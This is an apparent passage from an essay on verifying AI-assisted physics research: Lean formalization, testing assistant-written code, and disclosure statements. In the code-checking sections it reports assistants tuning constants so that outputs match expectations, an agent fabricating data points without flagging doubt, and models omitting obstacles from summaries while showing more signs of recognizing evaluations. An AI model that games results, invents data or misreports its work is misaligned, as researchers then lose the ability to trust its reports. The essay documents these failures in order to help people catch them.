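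Path integrals, which add up contributions from every possible configuration of a field, cause a different problem. For most theories with interacting particles, nobody has defined this sum rigorously, so a formalizer has no definition to write down. In a free theory, where particles don't interact, the sum is an infinite-dimensional version of the bell curve, which mathematicians can define. *Formalization of QFT* (2026), by Michael Douglas of the Yang–Mills committee and three co-authors, uses that definition. According to Krippendorf and colleagues, it constructs a free field in four dimensions and proves that the field satisfies a standard set of axioms for quantum field theory. The physicists chose the definitions and the strategy, and coding assistants such as Claude Code helped write the Lean code. The team first assumed some mathematical results and proved them later.

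Physlib, the main Lean library for physics, covers basic electromagnetism and parts of string theory, quantum field theory and quantum information. *Lean-Quantum* (2026) also mentions formalizations in quantum computation, error correction and optimization. These subjects were probably formalized first because they are close to pure mathematics.

### What formalization has found in earlier papers

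The Higgs field gives elementary particles their masses. In the Standard Model it is a single doublet, a pair of complex numbers at each point in space, and a popular extension adds a second doublet. The extended theory makes sense only if its potential energy is stable, meaning it never falls below some fixed number. A widely cited paper from 2006 gave a test for stability. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to add the result to Physlib as a routine exercise and found that the 2006 paper's main theorem was false.

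The potential has the form

V = K J₂(k) + K² J₄(k)

Here K is a positive number that measures the overall size of the fields, and k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes their relative arrangement. The 2006 paper claimed that the potential is stable exactly when, for every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This condition guarantees a lower limit on V for each k separately, but not a single limit that works for every k.

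In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². The condition holds, because J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and then k₂ must be zero as well. Now take k₁ = cos s and k₂ = −sin s for a small angle s. The lowest value of V as K varies is

−J₂²/(4J₄) = −¼ cot²(s/2)

This is about −100 for s = 0.1 and −10,000 for s = 0.01, so V has no lower limit. A correct test requires that J₄ is never negative and that a single constant c satisfies J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ wherever J₂ is negative. Readers and writers can easily confuse "each k has a limit" with "one limit works for every k" in prose, but these are different statements in Lean, which won't accept a proof of one as a proof of the other.

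The error probably did little damage. It affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use just the J₄ part, for which the 2006 conclusions still hold. But Tooby-Smith had chosen the paper because an error seemed unlikely, and it was one of the first physics research papers anyone had tried to formalize. He finds it worrying to extrapolate from this to the rest of the literature. One paper can't establish an error rate, but it is a good reason to check more papers. He wrote the Lean himself without extensive use of AI, so the discovery is evidence for formalization rather than for AI models.

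Meiburg and colleagues had a more reassuring experience formalizing a proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma. The lemma describes how quickly errors become rare when an experimenter uses many copies of a quantum state to distinguish it from a class of other states. The original proof, from 2010, turned out to have a gap, and they worked from one of the newer proofs. That proof subtracted one relative entropy from another. Relative entropy measures how different two states are, and it can be infinite. Infinity minus infinity has no agreed value, so Lean didn't allow the step. They rearranged the argument to use only sums, and the theorem still held.

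They caught this problem only because they had defined relative entropy to allow infinite values. Lean's usual convention would have replaced infinity with zero, hiding the problem and changing the theorem's meaning. In October 2025, their proof still assumed a few standard facts they had not yet formalized. Listing the proof's axioms at that point would have revealed these assumptions.

### Speed and cost

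Krippendorf and colleagues note that formalization used to be so slow that one line on paper could take a day to write in Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that early in 2026 he and a collaborator used language models to formalize two of their papers within a month. He says the code was very poor at first but has since become much better and much easier to produce. More than a dozen colleagues in his field have now formalized papers, including one who had never used Lean before March and has since produced several million lines of code.

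Taylor still decides how much to leave to the model. For a quick check that a theorem is correct, the model writes nearly everything. To explore a long proof or a whole field, he guides the definitions and statements himself. He also formalizes the parts of a long paper as he goes, so that he can find mistakes before he puts the parts together. He says he was probably the worst student in his Lean class, but he already knew what his theorems should say, and only about 10 hours of teaching were enough for him to check with confidence that the formal versions of his papers were right.

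Krippendorf and colleagues warn that contributors to shared libraries who use AI often save their own time by making more work for the volunteers who review and maintain those libraries. Models tend to prove lemmas that a library already contains and to put results in the wrong place. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but object to calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They think doing so would more likely cause lasting damage than merely waste resources.

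## Checking code written by an assistant

Most of the numbers and plots in research papers come from programs that nobody has formalized. Researchers have to test these programs, which is harder than testing much commercial software. The developers of an online shop know what a basket should cost, so they can write the right total into a test, and customers complain if the shop overcharges. A physicist often writes a program to find an answer nobody knows yet. A wrong program may also run without an error message and draw a believable curve.

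### How the code goes wrong

Suppose the physicist asks an assistant to simulate the clock's pendulum and compare its period with a student's measurements. The force that pulls the weight back is proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle. Textbook examples often replace sin θ with θ, which is accurate for small swings, and an assistant may use this approximation in a program meant for large ones. The simulated pendulum would then have the same period at every release angle. At 1 radian, the period should be 1.0663 times the small-swing period, but the program would give the small-swing period itself, and an animation of the swing would still look normal.

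Normalization errors come from dividing by the wrong total or multiplying by the wrong constant. Suppose a student takes five timings of a clock and the assistant calculates their standard deviation, a measure of spread. The usual formula for a sample of n measurements divides by n − 1 before taking the square root. The Python library NumPy divides by n by default, while pandas, another Python library, divides by n − 1. With five measurements, NumPy's default makes the spread about 11% too small. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) warns that scientific code often depends on a field's own conventions, which tools trained on general code don't capture well.

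A program can also hide a problem by substituting a default value:

```
try:
    L = float(open("rod_length.txt").read())
except FileNotFoundError:
    L = 1.0
```

If the file with the rod's length is missing, this code continues with a length of 1 metre. For a rod that is really 0.994 metres long, the calculated period is 0.3% too long. This error is hard to see on a plot, but it is about five times the effect the student would be trying to measure with swings of 0.1 radian.

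An assistant may also set a constant to match the expected output. If the simulation gives 1 where the student measured 1.0663, the right response is to look for the missing sine. An assistant told to make the curves agree could instead multiply the result by 1.0663. The program would then be right at 1 radian but wrong at half a radian, where the correct factor is 1.0159. Schwartz found both a wrongly simplified formula and adjusted parameters in his C-parameter project.

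When the same model writes the code and its tests, one misunderstanding can get into both. A test of the pendulum program might check that the total energy stays constant. If the program replaces sin θ with θ, it fails this test when the test uses the correct energy formula, because the energy rises by about 9% between the release at 1 radian and the lowest point. But an assistant that made this replacement may also use the small-angle formula for the energy, and then the test passes despite the error.

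Some mistakes come from the literature. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote code to simulate tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, trapped in a material. The agent worked from a published paper that had left out a term for the tritium that escapes as defects in the material heal. It left out the term too, so the program overestimated the trapped tritium. Extensive testing and human reviewers who were actively looking for faults revealed the omission, which automated checks alone had missed. In another case, the agent had to read experimental data points off a figure. It ignored some and made up others without expressing any doubt, and the researchers eventually read the figure by hand.

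### Audits of AI-written code

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 35% of code from language models was less robust than human-written code. Missing conditional checks, such as a test for an empty file, caused over 90% of the deficiencies. Without such a check, a program may produce a wrong number instead of crashing. A program that handles bad input poorly can still give the right answer on good input, so the 35% figure isn't the share of research results that are wrong. Newer models may also do better.

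Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested whether AI auditors can find faulty programs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote the programs for SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems from 16 scientific subfields into steps, each with numerical tests written by scientists. Dong selected 81 programs that failed these tests and 150 that passed, so the sample doesn't show how often Haiku makes mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra and Haiku then read each program eight times without seeing the tests. In the table, a program counts as flagged if, in at least one reading, an auditor reported a fault serious enough to block it.

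| Auditor | Stated task | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Whole problem | 88% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Single step | 73% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Whole problem | 41% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Single step | 26% | 18% |

Some of the false alarms in the first row were complaints that a program for one step didn't solve the whole problem. When Dong named the step as the task and gave the whole problem only as context, the false alarms fell by nearly half, but Terra also flagged fewer of the faulty programs. Haiku was much worse than Terra at finding faults in Haiku's own code, but that may be because Terra is the better auditor.

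When Terra read each program once, with the step as the stated task, it flagged 62% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones. If 10 out of 100 programs were wrong, it would flag about 6 of them and 18 correct ones. A researcher would have to investigate about 24 programs to find 6 mistakes, and would miss the other 4. Terra's real performance may be somewhat different, because an expert audit that Dong cites found contradictory instructions and overly strict tolerances in SciCode, so some of the "faulty" programs may be correct.

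Dong also had Haiku write two solutions to each of 540 general programming problems. Of these solutions, 110 passed the tests that Haiku had seen but failed hidden ones. Terra flagged 11% of the 110 in one reading and 30% in eight, but in eight readings it also flagged 16% of a sample of correct programs. Auditors from three model families missed 57 of the faulty programs in every reading. For 44 of these, two AI raters agreed that the instructions didn't specify what the program should do in the case that the hidden test covered. Researchers leave such gaps too, for example by asking for an average without saying how to treat missing data. An auditor can't reliably tell whether a program handles a case correctly if the instructions don't cover it, so it helps to write down how the program should treat unusual cases before asking for the code.

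### Tests for research code

A researcher can also run the program on problems whose answers, or some of their properties, are already known. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rules to Tools*, studied whether such checks help AI agents repair faulty SciCode programs. One check tested whether a numerical solution satisfied its equation to within one part in 100 million. All the agents received written descriptions of the checks and could run Python, but only half received the checks as finished code. Across 15 tasks, agents with only the descriptions fully repaired 26 of 30 programs, and those with finished checks repaired 29. In another group of 12 tasks, each set of agents repaired 13 of 24. Supplying the checks as code may help a little, but the samples are too small to be sure.

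The same study gives a good reason not to rely on one or two checks. Ning and colleagues prepared 14 checks for seven of the tasks. The checks caught all seven faults deliberately put into programs, but they flagged only one of seven programs that an AI system had written and that had failed SciCode's tests. A check can work as intended and still miss most real errors, because those errors are often not the ones its designers had in mind.

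The simplest test is to run the code on a **known analytic case**, a problem that someone has solved exactly on paper. The case must test the part of the code that might be wrong. For very small swings, the pendulum factor is 1, and the program that replaced sin θ with θ passes. At 170 degrees, where the weight starts almost directly above the pivot, the correct factor is 2.44, but the same program still gives 1.

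**An established implementation** can supply answers where no simple formula exists. The exact pendulum factor is 2/π times the complete elliptic integral, which the Python library SciPy can calculate. SciPy's function takes the square of sin(θ₀/2), whereas many textbooks define the integral in terms of sin(θ₀/2) itself. Passing sin(θ₀/2) to SciPy without squaring it gives about 1.17 at 1 radian instead of 1.0663. Two programs may therefore disagree only because their conventions differ, so the researcher has to check the conventions before changing the code. Agreement is weaker evidence if both programs follow the same flawed source, as the tritium case shows.

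**Conservation tests** are useful when nobody knows the answer, because energy, mass or electric charge must often stay constant. They can expose an unsuitable numerical method as well as a wrong equation. For example, Euler's method, the simplest way to advance a simulation, makes a pendulum gain energy. With time steps of 0.01√(L/g), the energy of a small swing grows by about 10% in 1,000 steps, which is less than two full periods. The physicist should take the energy formula from a textbook, not from the assistant that wrote the simulation.

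**Deliberately broken inputs** expose silent fallbacks. The program should stop with an error if the physicist renames the file with the rod's length or makes the length negative. NumPy returns "nan" (not a number) for the square root of a negative number, with only a warning, and some averaging functions skip nan values silently. Another useful test is to shuffle the measured periods among the release angles. If the program still reports that the period grows with the angle, the trend isn't coming from the data.

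### A convergence test

Most simulations advance in small steps, and their error should shrink in a predictable way as the steps get smaller. A convergence test checks this by running the program with a step h, then with h/2 and h/4. Suppose that two programs give these results:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Step h | 1.0400 | 1.04 |
| Step h/2 | 1.0100 | 1.02 |
| Step h/4 | 1.0025 | 1.01 |
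| First difference | 0.0300 | 0.02 |
| Second difference | 0.0075 | 0.01 |
| First difference ÷ second difference | 4 | 2 |

For a method of order p, the error is roughly Chᵖ when the step h is small, where C is a constant. Halving the step divides the error by 2ᵖ, so it also divides the difference between successive results by 2ᵖ. Program A's differences shrink by a factor of 4 = 2², so its method is second order. Program B's shrink by a factor of 2, so its method is first order.

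The physicist doesn't need to know the true answer to do this test. If the documentation describes program B's method as second order, something is probably wrong. One common cause is a cruder formula for the first step or at a boundary, which can reduce the accuracy of the whole calculation. The physicist can also use the results to estimate the limit. For program A, the remaining error is about a third of the last difference, or 0.0025, which gives 1.0000. For program B, the remaining error is about as large as the last difference, 0.01, which also gives 1.00.

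If these programs are supposed to calculate the pendulum factor at 1 radian, both are wrong, because the correct value is 1.0663. Program A could be accurately solving the pendulum equation with θ in place of sin θ. A convergence test can show that a program solves its equations accurately, but not that they are the right equations. The test is also unreliable if the steps are so large that the simple error formula doesn't apply, or so small that rounding errors dominate.

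### Obstacles that an agent doesn't report

When an agent works for hours, the researcher may read only its final summary. The summary should mention any problems the agent ran into, such as a missing data file, because its workarounds may have changed the result.

In November 2026, OpenAI found that its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two tests. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception".

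The tests may understate the problem in ordinary use. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

Researchers can give their own agents similar instructions, for example to list every missing input, failed command and substituted value. But a program that stops when a file is missing is a better safeguard, because it works even if the agent's summary leaves something out.

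### Reproducible and correct

A result is reproducible if someone else can run the same code on the same data and get the same number, but that number can still be wrong. The program with the default rod length gives a small-swing period of 2.0061 seconds every time anyone runs it without the file, but the clock's real period is 2.0000 seconds.

Dong's study tested this distinction. A program traced each number in a scientific report to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their results file or run log, but none of the 25 in which the report, the file and the log all contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, and its reasons were sound in 21 cases. Tracing numbers is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and reliably catches copying mistakes, but someone also has to check whether the results make sense.

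Reproducibility matters because other people can examine a program much more easily if they can run it, and they often can't run AI-written projects. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) found that coding agents produce projects that look complete but don't list all the software they need. Such a project may run on the physicist's laptop, where the unlisted software is already installed, but fail on computers without it.

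Rerunning the prompt is a poor substitute for keeping the code. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, explain that a model's output varies from one run to the next, and that companies change commercial models without changing their version names. In research they cite, changing only the formatting of a prompt shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A second run may therefore produce a program that uses a different numerical method or treats missing data differently. If the two programs give the same answer, that is some extra evidence that the answer is right, although both may contain the same mistake.

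Baltes and colleagues also describe an attempt to reproduce research on language models in software engineering. Of 18 papers that used OpenAI's models and supplied code or data, only five included enough to run, and rerunning them did not fully reproduce the original results in any case. These papers studied the models themselves, so reproducing the results required getting similar outputs from the models again. A physicist who used a model only to write a program can avoid that difficulty by saving the program.

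### What to archive

An archive for a paper with AI-written code should contain:

- the exact code behind each number and figure, with the input data and the tests;
- the versions of the programming language and libraries, and any random seeds (the starting values for random-number generators);
- the name and version of the model, the date and the settings, including any standing instructions to the agent;
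- the prompts and complete session logs, including failed runs.

The first two items let other people rerun the calculation. The prompts and logs help them find out why the code does what it does, for instance whether a constant came from a published table or from an attempt to make two curves agree.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether an AI auditor could detect four kinds of fault in automated machine-learning research, including data leakage (training a system on some of the data later used to test it) and choosing which results to report after seeing them all. With only the paper, the auditor did little better than chance, but it did much better when it also had the logs and code. The study recommends that journals and conferences require both for papers that AI systems produce. That seems sensible for assistant-written analyses too, although researchers may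 first have to remove private data from the logs.

Published guidelines mostly agree on the main points. *Ten Simple Rules* emphasizes human control and thorough testing. It is for anyone who writes scientific software that people will use more than once. Baltes and colleagues go into more detail about records, asking for model versions, prompts and session logs. They also ask for checks of a model's output against human judgment.

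*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that fix software bugs, is a good example of how to check such code. Claude wrote analysis code for the study. The researchers reviewed the code, compared parts of its output with values calculated by hand, and reproduced every reported statistic from the data they released. Reproducing the statistics confirmed that the published numbers came from the code and data, while the review and hand calculations gave the researchers reason to believe the code was correct.

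## What a disclosure statement should say about a derivation

Many readers never open a paper's archive, even when it contains everything needed to rerun a calculation. They rely on the paper, where the disclosure statement may be a single sentence at the end, such as "We used an AI model to assist with calculations." That sentence may be honest, but readers can't tell from it whether the model derived the paper's main formula or converted some units.

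### What disclosure is for

Readers need different information from a disclosure statement depending on whether they want to decide where to look for errors, reproduce a result, or see who deserves credit for it.

A disclosure statement should list which equations a model derived, which of them someone has checked, and how. If the physicist has rederived the pendulum formula in the clock paper by hand but nobody has checked a correction for friction, a referee with only one afternoon should spend it on the correction. The model's name may help her a little, since models fail in different ways, but the prompt hardly helps at all.

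Reproducing a derivation requires following its steps, so the complete derivation matters more than the prompt that led to it. Prompts and logs are essential when the paper makes a claim about the model itself, for instance that it found the formula without help. Readers then also need to know how many attempts failed.

Credit for a result depends on how it was produced. Tian and Narayanan point out that a short lemma can deserve prominent disclosure if it removed the main obstacle to a theorem, and that a later check by a person doesn't change where the lemma came from. They advise against dividing the work into percentages, because time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps and originality would each give a different figure. The acknowledgements in Hsu's paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics are an inadequate disclosure because they give no indication that GPT-5 proposed the central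 equation.

*Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors to a global consultation debated whether disclosure was mainly about accountability, reproducibility or ethical transparency. They agreed that a peer in the same field should be able to judge from a disclosure whether AI may have made the work less reliable. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, recommends disclosure to make reviewing easier. It calls on mathematicians to include a dedicated section that covers proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models.

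For a derivation, it seems right to put errors ahead of credit. A wrong coefficient can damage every later paper that uses it, whereas misplaced credit is unfair but doesn't change the formula.

### Tian and Narayanan's scheme

Tian and Narayanan, who work in information theory, classify AI-assisted results under five letters. Each letter has levels that start from 0.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
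|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: origin of the question | A person supplies a specific problem | A person supplies a broad question, and the AI system reshapes it enough to change the direction of the work | Given only a broad field, the AI system finds the question and explains why it is new and important | – |
| S: mode of AI use | A prompt, with brief follow-ups at most | A long exchange in which people correct and redirect the model | An automated loop with tools, evaluators or several agents | – |
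| A: analytical verification | Neither human experts nor a proof assistant have checked all the essential reasoning | The authors or their collaborators have checked all of it | A qualified expert who did not help to produce the proof has checked it | A proof assistant has checked a formalization |
| N: numerical certification | The proof doesn't depend on numerical work | Ordinary numerical evidence, such as a simulation | A rigorous certificate, with exact or interval arithmetic | Someone has independently reproduced the certificate, or a formal proof covers it |
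| T: exposition | AI writes the final text, and people direct it or review it briefly | The authors revise a text that came largely from AI | People write the text or substantially reorganize it | – |

A higher number isn't always better. S-2 is no more reliable than S-0, and a proof at N-0 may be more reliable than one at N-1 because it doesn't need computation. The A levels run roughly from weaker to stronger evidence, but even at A-3 someone has to compare the formal theorem with the claim in the paper. Tian and Narayanan acknowledge that their scheme doesn't record whether anyone has done so.

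Under Tian and Narayanan's rule, a result can be trusted only as far as its weakest indispensable link, so a high level for one part doesn't make up for a low level for another. Suppose that a proof reduces a theorem to a thousand inequalities and that two groups confirm them all with interval arithmetic. The computation is then at N-3, but if nobody has checked the reduction, the reasoning is at A-0 and the theorem is still provisional. Tian and Narayanan reach the same verdict on Papailiopoulos's deletion-channel proof. Similarly, a human-written proof doesn't reach A-1 if it uses even one unchecked AI-generated lemma.

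A link counts only if the result depends on it. A rough simulation that only illustrates a theorem doesn't weaken its proof, so the proof stays at N-0.

### Three proofs of one conjecture

According to the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, if you have a string of random bits and a noisy copy of it, the answer to a yes-or-no question about the original can't carry more information about the copy than any single bit of the original does. In September 2026, three groups posted proofs developed with AI assistance, and Tian and Narayanan classified each one.

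Ky and Tran chose the approach themselves and used ChatGPT to develop proofs, prepare verification code and revise the text. They documented their exact and interval computations well enough for N-2. Tian and Narayanan left the A level blank because Ky and Tran accepted responsibility for the paper but didn't state that a person had checked the whole argument. They also left S blank because Ky and Tran didn't describe how they had worked with the model.

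Chen and colleagues described a long collaboration with Google's Gemini in a multi-agent system, which combines S-1 and S-2. They reported that Lean had checked the entire proof, including the numerical certificates, so their result reached A-3 and N-3.

Mahdavifar and Beirami's paper needed two classifications. AI systems produced the proof of the conjecture under the authors' direction, and the proof is classified A-3 because it was formalized in Lean. The authors also studied what happens when the answer consists of several bits instead of one, and they directed this part more closely. They constructed examples that beat the obvious choice for eight or more bits. Their searches found no such example for two to seven bits, and they conjectured that none exists. The searches are at N-1, which is enough for a conjecture but not for a theorem. A single label for the whole paper would have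 given this new conjecture some of the formal proof's credibility.

These formal proofs settle the conjecture, but they don't show that Ky and Tran's derivation is correct, since an invalid argument can end in a true statement. Anyone who wants to use their method on another problem still needs to know whether someone checked the derivation.

### How often the statements were too thin

Tan's two papers on a noisy channel shared by two senders are easier to classify. Tan names the tools he used, including OpenAI's Codex, and states in each paper that he independently verified every mathematical statement and proof in the final version. Tian and Narayanan call this unusually explicit evidence for A-1. But Tan doesn't identify the lemmas that a model helped to formulate, so a referee can't tell from the disclosure which steps might be worth rechecking.

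Even a check by named experts can be hard to classify. The two experts who reportedly checked parts of the counterexample to Marton's inner bound had also guided the investigation. Tian and Narayanan couldn't tell whether the check was independent, so they recorded it as "A-1/A-2".

Their table covers 24 results, and 14 of them have at least one blank. The S level is missing for 11 and the A level for nine. Seven of the other ten have at least one level that Tian and Narayanan had to infer. Only three results are fully classified without inference, and one of these is Tian's own. Tian and Narayanan chose the cases as illustrations, so these figures don't give a rate for the whole field. A blank means only that readers can't tell from the public record whether anyone checked the proof.

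Tian and Narayanan's own disclosure also gives rather little detail. They used AI systems to propose and refine the classifications, and they say that they directed the process and revised the text. But they don't name a model or say that they checked every classification against its source.

### Why accepting responsibility doesn't show that anyone checked

Many disclosure statements end with the authors taking full responsibility for the paper. This commits them to answer for it if the paper is wrong. The physicist could sincerely accept responsibility for the pendulum formula without having read its derivation, just as a company can guarantee a product it hasn't tested.

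Readers of traditional papers rarely had to worry about this difference, because authors who derived a result by hand had to go through every step at least once. Readers could therefore reasonably presume A-1. An author who receives a finished derivation from a model can publish it without going through any of the steps, so readers can infer much less from the same sentence about responsibility.

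Tian and Narayanan therefore don't count acceptance of responsibility as a check. They left the A level blank for Tandon's work on error-free communication and Shmalo's on threshold functions, although both accepted responsibility. Shmalo also had models review the proof, but models that audit one another don't count as an independent expert. Wu, who had GPT-5.6 Sol find a proof about entropy, received A-1 because Wu not only accepted responsibility but also described simplifying the argument, developing a self-contained proof and writing the paper.

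Weaver, Perkins and Seghers (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, a set of conference slides, arrange such claims on a ladder. In the clock paper, the steps might look like this:

- Attestation: the physicist takes responsibility for the pendulum formula.
- Review: she has read the derivation.
- Audit: she has also examined the session log and the test results.
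- Replication: she has derived the formula again or confirmed it by another method.

The ladder is useful because it distinguishes reading a derivation from redoing it. "We reviewed all AI output" describes the ladder's second step, reading, where even a careful reader can miss a serious error, as Schwartz did with Claude's factorization formula.

### Disclosing only what affects methods or analysis

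Avi Staiman, who runs a company that helps researchers publish in English, argues in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* that demanding and vague disclosure requirements have led researchers to hide their AI use. He wants authors to tick a few categories instead of describing their workflow. They would have to declare AI use in areas such as data processing, statistical analysis and code, where it can affect whether others can reproduce the result, but not in brainstorming, editing or translation. Authors would also confirm that they take responsibility and that AI didn't replace their judgement in analytical decisions.

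Staiman's rule is attractive because it focuses attention where mistakes do the most harm. A referee gains little from learning that a model improved the grammar. But Staiman's table of research stages has no row for derivations. The closest is statistical analysis and modelling, which would need explicit disclosure. Staiman exempts brainstorming on the grounds that ideas don't affect reproducibility. Authors who received a central equation as a model's suggestion, as Hsu did, might reasonably put it under either heading. The rule serves readers looking for errors much better than those who want to know who had the idea.

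### Lists of uses

A list of what to disclose leaves less to interpretation, and many researchers seem to need one. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, reports that Oxford University Press updated its guidelines after a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, uses such a list. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires disclosure when a model formulates mathematical claims, supplies critical ingredients for proofs or helps to write them. It only recommends disclosure for searching the literature, editing prose and about a dozen other tasks. The conference also provides a template for authors to state what they used AI for, what they didn't use it for, and that they have reviewed all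 AI-assisted work. In a note in the template, the conference asks them to give details of the review, for instance by stating that two authors tested the code.

Two papers that follow this pattern show why that elaboration matters. In *RISR*, a paper on finding equations that fit scientific data, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disclose that AI tools helped to formulate mathematical claims and write proofs. They state that they reviewed all AI-assisted work, but they don't name a tool, a claim, a proof or a checker, so a reader knows only that some of the mathematics deserves attention.

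*HEPUKE* (Shang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI agents for particle physics, gives more detail. It states that a coding assistant helped write the system, that the authors reviewed and tested the code, and that they found and corrected several defects the model had introduced. It also states that they didn't use AI to prove mathematical claims, because the paper has no formal proofs. Admitting the defects makes the statement more credible, since it suggests that someone checked the code. Listing them would have made it more useful, because similar ones may remain.

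A list ensures that authors consider each task, but not that they describe their checks. Its categories can also overlap. ICLR requires disclosure for implementing methods but only recommends it for creating or editing software code, though these are often the same activity.

### The draft standard from the research-integrity conference

The World Conference on Research Integrity, which met in May 2026, has started writing one standard for all fields. Its organizers call the draft the Vancouver Standard and expect to refine it in late 2026 and early 2027.

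*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proposals for the second round of consultation. Authors would disclose AI use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgement, or otherwise substantively influences the research or how they report it. The test would be whether a peer would reasonably need to know about the use to understand how they did the research or to judge its reliability. Checking the result later wouldn't remove the obligation, so someone who let a model choose how to derive a formula would have to disclose this even if they then confirmed the formula by hand. Spellchecking and formatting would generally be exempt.

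The main advantage of a common standard is that readers and software could compare statements across journals. The draft also addresses papers that have no disclosure statement. At present, the omission may mean that the authors didn't use AI, considered their use trivial, hid it, or never thought about it. One option is to require a statement in every paper, even if it only confirms that there is nothing to disclose. The objections are that this singles out AI and adds to everyone's paperwork.

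The draft sorts AI use into 18 tasks, including hypothesis development, code generation and quantitative data analysis, but none of them is deriving an equation or proving a theorem. Individual fields could add their own subcategories, and mathematicians and theoretical physicists would probably need to.

The draft also offers several sample wordings for verification. The generic one is "The authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content." In a more rigorous-sounding version, at least two authors review everything, verify it against primary sources and benchmark it "where applicable". In the descriptive versions, named authors explain what they did, such as rerunning every analysis with established scripts. The descriptive wording is the best model for a derivation. A reader of the rigorous-sounding version can't tell which test anyone applied to which equation, or whether benchmarking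 was applicable.

Another open question is where the disclosure should go. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, recommends the methods section, where authors would treat AI tools like any other research instrument. Many theoretical papers have no methods section. Weaver and colleagues note that a separate statement is easier to find but may lose its meaning away from the research it describes. For a derivation, authors can easily put a short remark beside the equation and the details in a statement at the end.

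### Detailed logs

Critics of fuller disclosure object that it would burden authors with producing records that nobody reads. Staiman argues that editors have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate prompt logs. *As researchers aim for universal AI disclosure guidelines* (Jones, 2026) describes a proposal at the conference that researchers should disclose AI idea generation even if none of the ideas reach the paper. Dozens of people in the room strongly disagreed, and only a few strongly agreed. Adya Misra thought that readers need to know only that the authors used AI and take responsibility, and that the rest "seems like a waste of time".

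The objection is a good reason not to print logs in papers, because a project as long as Schwartz's would produce a record that no referee could read. But it doesn't apply to a paragraph that names the equations and the checks, which a referee can read in a minute. Misra's minimum would leave out the information that the referee of the clock paper needs.

Logs are still worth keeping, because they may be the only way to find out how an error arose. Even if people don't read them, AI auditors already do better when they have logs and code. Tian and Narayanan suggest that publications may come to have two layers, a detailed record that AI systems can search and an account written for people. It would be difficult to make sure that the two agree.

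Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes a middle course in which researchers keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped. For a derivation, the entries might include a sign convention, an approximation or a formula borrowed from a related problem. Models' derivations often go wrong at these choices, which are hard to reconstruct from memory months later.

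### Rewriting a vague statement

The clock paper's authors could replace "We used an AI model to assist with calculations" with something like this (the details are invented):

> We wrote equation 4, the exact integral for the period, by hand. Claude Opus 5.5 (chat interface, 3 November 2026) expanded it to give equation 7, the series in the release angle. MR rederived the θ₀² and θ₀⁴ coefficients by hand without looking at Claude's working. JS compared equation 7 with a numerical integration of equation 4 at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 radians, and the error fell by factors of 68 and 65 with successive halvings of the angle. Claude wrote the integration script, and JS checked its output against SciPy's elliptic integral. The θ₀⁶ coefficient in equation 8 comes from Claude, and nobody has derived it by hand. We use it only to estimate the error in equation 7. The archive contains the prompts, the replies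 and the script.

A referee can act on almost every sentence. She knows that equation 4 came from people, so any mistake in the physics is theirs. She can see that the hand derivation was done from scratch, not by reading through Claude's version. She can also judge whether the numerical test was strong enough. The error fell by a factor of about 64 each time the angle halved, as it should. If she has time to check only one thing, it should be the coefficient in equation 8.

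In Tian and Narayanan's scheme, equation 7 is at F-0, S-0, A-1 and N-0. It is at N-0 because the hand derivation would hold without the numerical test. Equation 8 is at A-0, which weakens any claim about how accurate equation 7 is, but not equation 7 itself. The statement omits who wrote the text, so the T level is blank. Another sentence could fix that, although a reader looking for errors doesn't need it.

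Authors who kept notes can write such a paragraph in a few minutes. If they can't write it because nobody remembers who checked the coefficients, they have found out before publication that the coefficients may not have been checked.

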